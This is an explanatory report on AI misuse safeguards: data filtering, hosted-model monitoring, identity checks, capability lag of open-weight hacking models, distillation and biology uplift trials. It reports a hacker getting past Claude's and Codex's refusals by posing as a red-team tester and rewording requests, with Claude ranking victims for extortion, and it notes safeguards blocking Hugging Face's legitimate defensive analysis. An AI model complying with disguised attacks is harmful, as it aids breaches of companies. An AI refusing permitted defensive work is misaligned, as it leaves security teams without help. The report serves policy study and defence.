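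*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of filtering dangerous material out of training data. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). They trained one on an unfiltered collection of text and the others on versions with material on dangerous biology removed.

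Their filter first searched every document for technical terms that another AI model had drawn from papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training set. A small classifier could then select which of the flagged documents to exclude. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection.

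The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model could not compare the choices, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities.

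O'Brien and colleagues then acted as attackers and trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps. Attackers usually need no more than several hundred steps to undo safeguards that developers add after training, and the researchers report that filtering did more than ten times better than such methods.

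They admit that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone who can manage 100 can probably afford thousands more. They expect attackers to have more difficulty finding suitable text. The questions and papers used in the experiment come from a set of benchmarks that cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise to assemble. This should hinder a lone individual far more than a state weapons programme, which already employs such experts.

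O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biology to the training data, hoping that a model trained on falsehoods would be harder to correct than one that lacked the information. This had no clear benefit over filtering and often increased the models' scores.

### Where filtering falls short

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a relevant passage with each question, the filtered models answered well. A second technique, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, reduced this problem, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right documents could also read them without a model. This reasoning works for an attacker who needs one fact, but a beginner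 may find the documents and still need help to understand them.

Filtering works best against misuse that depends on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it does much less about a model's general tendencies, such as using abusive language or going along with harmful requests. It is also poorly suited to fraud, since writing a convincing fake letter from a bank takes no secret knowledge. Hacking is difficult to filter out because programmers and intruders rely on many of the same skills. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering could remove a model's hacking ability without damaging its programming ability.

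Even in biology, whether filtering works may depend on how the developer does it. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Developers seldom publish enough detail about their filters for outsiders to work out why one failed.

In experiments so far, filtering training data has worked better on larger models, even though they might be expected to piece together whatever was removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their largest filtered model was as weak at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents produced only a thirtyfold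 difference, though it also worked better as the models grew.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by using the documents they had filtered out. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker would need to restore the model to the level of an unfiltered one. Compared with filtering alone, the attacker needed about three times as many tokens for their smallest model and 20 times as many for their largest, which had about a billion parameters.

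The absolute numbers are less reassuring. The attacker needed about 2.1 million tokens for the largest model, roughly one ten-thousandth of its original training text. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood far more tokens, but that study measured answers to factual questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical writing, an ability that probably recovers sooner. All these models are also small. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, about 46 times as many as the largest model in any of the three studies. To find out whether the trend continues, a developer would have to train a model of that size on filtered data from the beginning.

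### How one hacker used two hosted models

A company that hosts its model can use every layer of safeguards at once, but attackers still get through. In June 2026, security researchers at OALABS described a hacker who had broken into a friend's server and was using it to attack other companies. Before removing him, the server's owner copied the hacker's files. They included full logs of more than 1,000 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, agents that write and run programs for their users.

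The hacker breached at least 14 companies with little expertise of his own. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he typically gave Claude a vague instruction and let it find exposed systems, write the attack and collect the data. He also carelessly revealed his full name by asking Claude to improve his CV. The logs do not show whether he made any money.

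Across all these sessions, Claude flagged nine requests as violations of its rules, and Codex flagged one. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* explains that the attacker presented everything as an authorised red-team exercise, in which a company pays specialists to attack its own systems. When a model objected, he usually reworded the request and carried on. Most of the objections came after he had stolen the data, when he asked how to profit from it and his work first clearly differed from a legitimate test. Even so, Claude eventually wrote a report titled "Goldmine" that ranked the victims by how much money he might get from them.

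Both models were at least a generation old, and newer ones can be much stricter. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested models on hacking exercises that security students and professionals use for practice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of attempts, and Anthropic's Fable 5 refused all 117. But OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the exercises. Strict safeguards on a new model achieve less if the same company still sells an older one that will do the work.

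Krebs on Security (2026) describes another case, in which an apparently unskilled, Russian-speaking hacker used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices across at least 55 countries in five weeks. Spreading the work over several services makes monitoring harder, because each company may see only part of an attack. Cisco's Talos group found that hackers of all skill levels were using mostly closed models, despite those models' safeguards, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

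That last finding is some evidence against the view that safeguards simply push criminals towards open models. Hackers seem to prefer hosted models when they can get away with misusing them, perhaps because those models are better or easier to use. But OALABS and Talos both worked from logs that hackers had left exposed. Careful criminals are less likely to appear in those logs, and people who gave up after a refusal may not appear at all.

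Monitoring sometimes catches skilled attackers. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Hosting also lets a company fix weaknesses after they are found. The Next Web reported that the research group FAR.AI had found hundreds of jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that work on many different requests. The companies can fix these for every customer.

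### The same request from a defender and a criminal

The OALABS hacker succeeded mainly because security professionals make the same requests every day. A tester hired by a bank looks for exposed systems, writes code to exploit a flaw and checks what data an intruder could take. A criminal does the same things without the bank's permission, but the model cannot detect that difference. OALABS doubted that even people could reliably distinguish the two by their work alone.

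The terrorism pilot found a similar weakness. When the testers kept a request's technical content the same but changed the stated reason from causing harm to doing research, the models fulfilled 42% of requests, up from 17%. Malicious users can therefore get the same leniency as genuine researchers by claiming to do research.

If models refused more requests, they would stop more criminals but also hinder more defenders. Safeguards hindered Hugging Face, the site that hosts many open-weight models, after OpenAI models broke into its systems during a test. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company's security team asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyse records of the attack, but Anthropic's safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained live attack commands. The company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself instead. OALABS had a milder problem when Claude objected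 several times to helping build a tool for reading the hacker's logs.

Companies cannot just ban everyone who looks suspicious, because when few customers are criminals, even accurate monitoring can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a service has a million customers, of whom 100 are criminals, and its monitoring catches 90% of the criminals but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 criminals and 9,999 innocent people, so only about one flagged customer in 112 is a criminal. Staff would have to investigate each case, and the innocent customers flagged would include many of the security workers who most need the service.

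Researchers have tried to define more carefully which requests a model should refuse. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) propose criteria for when an AI agent should refuse a hacking task, and ways to test whether it does. For biology, *BioTIER* (2026) grades requests by risk and recommends different access for different users. Grading should work better in biology than in security, because few people need the most dangerous biological information, while thousands have a legitimate reason to write attack code.

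Verifying that customers have permission to test a system would help more than trying to guess their intent more accurately. An AI company could ask them to prove that they control the system, much as website owners prove that they control a domain before they receive a security certificate. If a service had enforced this check, the OALABS hacker could not have used it to attack other companies' servers. The check would not stop someone from developing an attack against a copy of a program on their own computer and later using that attack elsewhere.

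### What identity checks can add

OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. These checks let a company relax its filters for known professionals. They also make bans harder to evade, since an offender cannot return with just a new email address, and they give the police a name to start from.

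Identity checks could also make monitoring more useful. In the example above, suppose the checks cleared 90% of the innocent customers whom the system had flagged, and none of the criminals. About 1,000 innocent customers would remain, and roughly one in 12 of the customers still flagged would be a criminal. Staff could realistically investigate a list like that.

Some attackers would get past identity checks by using stolen accounts. The OALABS hacker was using a copy of Claude Code that he had taken from a software developer, together with the developer's past sessions, so a check on that account would have confirmed the identity of an honest customer. He also had other stolen copies in storage and could probably have continued after losing one. Companies can make stolen accounts harder to misuse by asking users to prove who they are again before risky work, or by looking for sudden changes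 in how someone uses an account. The developer had been designing websites, so monitoring ought to detect an abrupt switch to breaking into companies.

A state can get round identity checks by setting up a company or recruiting someone who already has access, and a verified professional can still commit a crime. Strict checks also exclude some people with good reasons to use a model, such as independent researchers without an employer to vouch for them.

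Identity checks may be most useful when combined with filtered training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave dangerous knowledge out of a hosted model and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. Someone who jailbroke the public service would find much less to extract, and a thief who copied the weights would not get the database. This could work for biology, where much of the danger lies in particular facts. It offers little protection against hacking, because a model needs many of the skills used in hacking to write and repair ordinary software.

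## How long a withheld capability stays exclusive

Filters and identity checks on a hosted model do little to prevent misuse once criminals can download an equally capable model. The benefit of controlling access therefore depends on the capability lag, which is the time until such a model becomes available to download. Several groups have now measured this lag. An early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI withheld in 2019.

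### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, which was new at the time. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. In February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November.

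Other teams caught up well before then. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. But OpenAI knew of nobody who had published a full-size model. Hugging Face, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had also decided to release their models in stages.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then replicated GPT-2. They had never worked on language models, but they adapted another team's code, collected web pages similar to GPT-2's training data, and used about $50,000 worth of computing to train a copy with 1.5 billion parameters. They and their colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the copy predicted text about as well as the original on most tests, and they published the weights. They argued that secrecy was pointless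 because so many people could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed copying.

The largest GPT-2 model stayed exclusive for about six months, and OpenAI continued to withhold it for more than two months after a close substitute became freely available. This is a small-scale example of the unilateralist's curse, since one group released a substitute while several other capable groups held back.

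OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model probably prevented little harm. When OpenAI published the last and largest version, it had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the smaller ones. Survey respondents also rated the largest model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest's, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) took a mocking tone that people giving later warnings have had to overcome.

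Leading models now cost thousands of times as much to train as the students' copy, so a pair of students could not replicate one. Even so, withheld capabilities have not stayed exclusive for much longer.

### How testers measure the lag

AISI, Britain's testing institute, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It tests an open-weight model, finds an earlier closed model that did about as well, and counts the months between their releases. It tests individual hacking skills separately from whole attacks, because a model can be good at the skills and still be unable to carry out a whole attack.

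AISI tests individual skills with 70 short tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code. A person with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of them, while eight would need an expert with at least ten years in the field. A model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

To test models on whole attacks, AISI builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks with weaknesses. In one, The Last Ones, the attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

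In July 2026 AISI published its first figures on how far open models lag behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. On the range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the range results less, partly because it has few ranges. The score also can't be used to tell whether a model stalled because it couldn't break into the next machine or because it lost track of a long plan.

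CAISI, the American testing centre, also rated GLM-5.2 as equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking. But it rated the model's general ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

The capability also became cheaper as other models caught up. At the developers' advertised prices, each of AISI's runs on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but did not get as far. An attacker who can afford many failed attempts might prefer a weaker model at that price.

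### Kimi K3 in July

AISI had compared GLM-5.2 with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded. It warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. It could soon check this with Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by the 27th, and AISI and CAISI tested the model together before then.

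They first used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model is given a flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation, because a model able to exploit even one flaw in ten would have only about a 1% chance of failing on all 41.

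ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, such as making the browser crash. With partial credit included, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

The gap was smaller on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do that, in April. An open model repeated the result, though much less reliably, about a hundred days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

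### From Mythos Preview to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anthropic withheld two models, Mythos Preview from 7 April and Mythos 5 from 9 June, so how long Mythos stayed exclusive depends on which model is meant. Another American company, OpenAI, matched much of Mythos Preview's ability with GPT-5.5. It released that model on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, according to data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-5.5 in response, so it must have been developing the capability already.

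How GPT-5.5 compared with Mythos Preview depended on the test. CAISI later gave GPT-5.5 40.7% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview, but GPT-5.5 scored higher on a set of hacking puzzles, with 70.5% against 65.6%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed a test range called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, three times. AISI's Mythos Preview results came from a newer version than the one it had first tested, so the model's ability had grown after the announcement.

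This part of the record supports the claim that a rival will supply whatever a careful developer withholds. But OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 only as a hosted service, and nobody could yet download a comparable model.

Z.ai came closer in mid-August with GLM-5.3, which it made by training GLM-5.2 much further, including on finding flaws in software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the results of Z.ai's own tests. On CyberGym, where a model has to find a flaw in source code and confirm it by triggering an error, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's score but well behind Mythos 5's 78.0%.

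GLM-5.3 had therefore caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. It may have been closer to Mythos Preview, which scored only slightly higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, at 57.2%. These two scores are only roughly comparable because they came from different testers, although both testers got similar results for GLM-5.2 (21.4% from CAISI and 24.4% from Z.ai).

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and meanwhile offered the model to selected security partners in controlled environments, Axios reported. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its models had already found more than 2,400. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Two weeks is short compared with a lag of several months. But Z.ai publishes its models, so its use of staged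 access is some evidence that competitors also imitate caution.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, matching closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's launch would place it at the level of closed models in early 2026, before Mythos Preview, a weaker result than its CyberGym score suggests.

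Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. AISI gave both models the same tools and switched off Mythos 5's safeguards, according to Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. Martin reported the scores:

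- On a small company network called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two.
- On a harder version of the same network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once. Mythos 5 came close but never finished.
- Neither model completed Zero Energy, the hardest range.

Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. It was the first open-weight model to reach this level, 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5. AISI did not compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos Preview. But if Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, then Mythos Preview led open-weight models on tests like these for at most seven months.

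| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and withholds it | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 as a hosted model | 16 |
| 9 June | Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to a few partners and sells Fable 5 | 63 |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3, which completes The Last Ones once in ten attempts | 100 |
| Mid-August | Z.ai launches GLM-5.3, which equals Mythos 5 on CyberGym but not ExploitBench | About 130 |
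| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5 on new ranges | 211 |

By then, the leading developers had more capable models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke into the hardest network in every run they completed, although AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

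### Learning from the leader

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks how companies with so much less computing power stay only months behind.

Followers catch up partly because they know what is possible. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, despite having little public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, sometimes with several times less computing power. They could skip many of the failed experiments because they knew roughly what they were trying to build. Researchers also move between companies and talk to one another.

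A company that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders also learn from followers, especially those that publish their models. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods alone could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

### How much distillation explains

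A follower can also use distillation to copy what the leader's model has learned. By spring 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google complained that someone had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to extract the way it reasons.

The accusations became official on 8 September, when three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies called the distillation "industrial-scale", according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. One American official told Reuters that Washington regarded it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

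Experiments with DeepSeek's R1 show how much ability distillation can transfer. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics test, close to R1's 79.8%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained the same way scored only 28.9%. Developers can distill a model with about 4 billion tokens of answers, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

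Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a follower manage with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. A distilled model may do well on popular tests but worse on other tasks. A developer usually has to let a model learn by trial and error to make it reason well across many kinds of task, as Z.ai did when it had GLM-5.3 practise on software flaws. Z.ai has not disclosed the data it used for GLM-5.3, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model's ability came from practice and how much from American models.

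If the American official is right, developers can lengthen the lag by policing their customers or keeping their best models off the market. Mythos Preview was never on general sale, so competitors could not buy its answers. But Anthropic began selling Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, five months before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Fable 5's filters would have blocked many answers about hacking but let many about programming through. No public evidence shows that Moonshot distilled Fable 5, but it could have, so the Mythos case doesn't show how long a capability would stay exclusive if its developer sold nothing based on it.

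### Theft and leaks

Theft could reduce the lag to almost nothing, since a stolen copy is as good as the original. Smaller models have already leaked. In 2022 the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked 12 days after the company offered it as a hosted service and before it had published them, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later.

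Both companies had intended to share their weights, so they probably guarded them less closely than Anthropic guards Mythos. The cases still show that when staged access involves handing over weights, one careless or disloyal recipient can end it by leaking them. The Glasswing partners used a hosted model, so they did not need the weights.

### Falling costs

A capability becomes cheaper to reproduce as chips and training methods improve, even if no one copies or steals it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of these improvements. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of ability. The performance effect is that a developer spending the same amount reaches a higher level than before. The richest developers can use better training methods too, so they may keep their lead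 while everyone improves.

The biggest spenders will tend to discover a dangerous capability first, which gives them a chance to warn others and build defences. But poorer developers will be able to afford it later. Even if the lag stays the same, the danger can grow, because the models that criminals can download keep getting better. In December, AISI found that the lag had broadly held but open models had become much more capable.

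Simple arithmetic shows how falling costs and distillation may work together. Suppose the cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, and a follower can spend only 1/*k* of what the leader spent. The follower can afford the same ability after *t* years, where:

*t* = log *k* / log *g*

If the leader spends ten times as much as the follower and costs fall threefold a year, the follower waits about 2.1 years. That is much longer than the lags testers have measured. If distillation cuts the follower's costs by a further factor of five, only a twofold difference remains, and the wait falls to about seven and a half months.

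The threefold and fivefold figures are only illustrative, and the tenfold difference is between companies' whole computing budgets rather than the costs of particular models. But without distillation, the follower in this example would need almost a year and a half longer, so a developer might lengthen the lag considerably by preventing distillation, even though it can't stop the general fall in costs.

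### When two laboratories reach the same result

Withholding a discovery is different from withholding a model, because anyone who understands a new mathematical method can use it without the model that found it. A rival may also find the method independently.

In October 2026, models from two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had stood since 1999. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once, and held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI published its refutation, with a computer-checked proof, on 26 October. Anthropic wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core of the paper's method on 16 October, without human input.

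Anthropic's model found the method ten days before OpenAI published, so the model can't have learned it from OpenAI's paper. If Anthropic had kept the result secret, the result would have stayed exclusive for ten days. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's publication. The two companies later said they had separately found the weaknesses in elliptic-curve cryptography, apparently within about a month of each other.

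These cases suggest that when one leading company's models can make a discovery, another's may be about to make it too. The companies train their models in similar ways and use them on the same famous problems. So it is risky to assume that a dangerous finding will stay secret just because one company has agreed not to disclose it.

When OpenAI and Anthropic announce the same result, that is weaker evidence about how soon anyone else would achieve it. Both have unreleased models and huge amounts of computing power, which most criminals and many governments lack. People also notice when two companies announce the same result, while a discovery made by only one may stay secret for years. GCHQ's early work on public-key cryptography, for example, attracted no attention until others had repeated it.

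### Why the estimates differ

| Tester and date | What the tester compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking, open models from January to September | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, models since January | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
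| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

These estimates differ partly because they concern different abilities. According to Epoch AI's figures, open models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. None of the estimates covers biology, where a lag of a few months would matter most if Amodei's fears are justified.

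Estimates of how long a capability stays exclusive also depend on the test used. Developers know the public tests and can train for them, deliberately or not. Z.ai said GLM-5.2 ranked roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at programming. But on a private programming test that the model could not have seen, CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

Some comparisons rest on very few attempts. A model that succeeds in three attempts out of ten could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. AISI's results on Doing Life therefore don't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better than Mythos 5, or even its equal. AISI's conclusion that the two performed comparably is more convincing because it covers several ranges, but small differences could easily be due to chance.

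The measured lag also depends on when testers measure it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. Testers who measure the lag only when a strong new open model appears therefore measure it at its shortest.

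Most estimates are backward-looking, comparing an open model with an older closed one. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from a forward-looking gap. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know the forward-looking gap, meaning how long competitors will take to match that model. Past lags are only a guide to this, because a sudden advance by the leader could take longer to copy, while a new training method might let a follower catch up quickly.

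The same lag in months is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. AISI measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, where length is how long the task would take a human expert. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If the length doubled every eight months, as AISI had estimated in November 2025, the same lead would allow tasks only 1.4 to 1.8 times as long. Defenders might therefore have fewer months to prepare than before but a larger technical advantage during them.

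The leader's head start can be longer than release dates indicate. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview to find flaws before it announced the model, and Raschka notes that other laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. The gap between when two companies acquired a capability may therefore be longer or shorter than the gap between their announcements.

Not everyone can run a new open model as soon as its weights are public, because the largest models need expensive servers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a powerful home computer matched the leading models from a year or less before. A lone attacker who wants to avoid hosted services may therefore have to wait longer than the headline figures suggest.

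However, those figures may overstate how long a criminal with rented servers must wait for a comparable capability. AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version of Mythos 5 that had its safeguards switched off. Anthropic had never offered that version to the public, and ordinary customers cannot switch off the safeguards themselves. Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it refused none of AISI's hacking tasks.

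## How much access to AI adds to the harm bad actors can do

A downloadable model that refuses nothing is dangerous only if it helps people do harm they could not have done otherwise. If a criminal could have built the same attack with a search engine and free tools, keeping the model from him achieves little. Researchers have tried to measure in experiments how much difference access to a model makes, and investigators have seen some of that difference in real crimes.

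### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the usual way of estimating marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. Their method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Find out how much of this harm happens without open models.
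3. Find out how people already defend against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models make it worse.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. For example, a study might show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but not whether the same information is on the internet. That finding could be correct without showing that publishing the model had made anyone less safe.

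They then tried the method on two threats. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used automatic tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They stated three assumptions behind this second judgement: defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. All three looked reasonable in February 2024, but the one about access is much less secure now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 at hacking. The method still works, but someone has to apply it again to each generation of models.

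### How small steps add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the risk of an attack by no more than 10% over the risk with the best model already available. If every release uses its full allowance, the risk more than doubles after eight releases and is more than ten times higher after 25. Every developer has followed the rule, because each release is compared only with the one before it.

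The regulator could instead compare every model with a fixed baseline, such as what people can do with the internet alone. This would measure the total increase, but it would exaggerate the benefit of withholding any one model, because attackers would still have the others. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore needs the first comparison, while a government deciding how much to spend on defence, or whether to set limits for the whole industry, needs the second.

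People also disagree about which models to count as already available. Zhang notes that developers often struggle to agree on a shared baseline. An open model that is only as capable as a closed one may add a lot to the harm criminals can do if the closed model reliably refuses harmful requests, but very little if they can easily get round the closed model's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safer.

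### Novices in a laboratory

The best controlled evidence comes from biology, where early trials found little effect. In January 2024 OpenAI reported a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students did tasks related to making a biological weapon, some using GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. But participants only answered questions, and someone who knows the steps may still be unable to carry them out.

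The research group Active Site tested that directly in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but their only instruction was safety training and four hours beforehand on how to use AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

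The AI group could choose among the leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. GPT-5 was also available for the last two weeks.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. But the AI group did better on most individual tasks. For instance, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. They also generally got further before they failed. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

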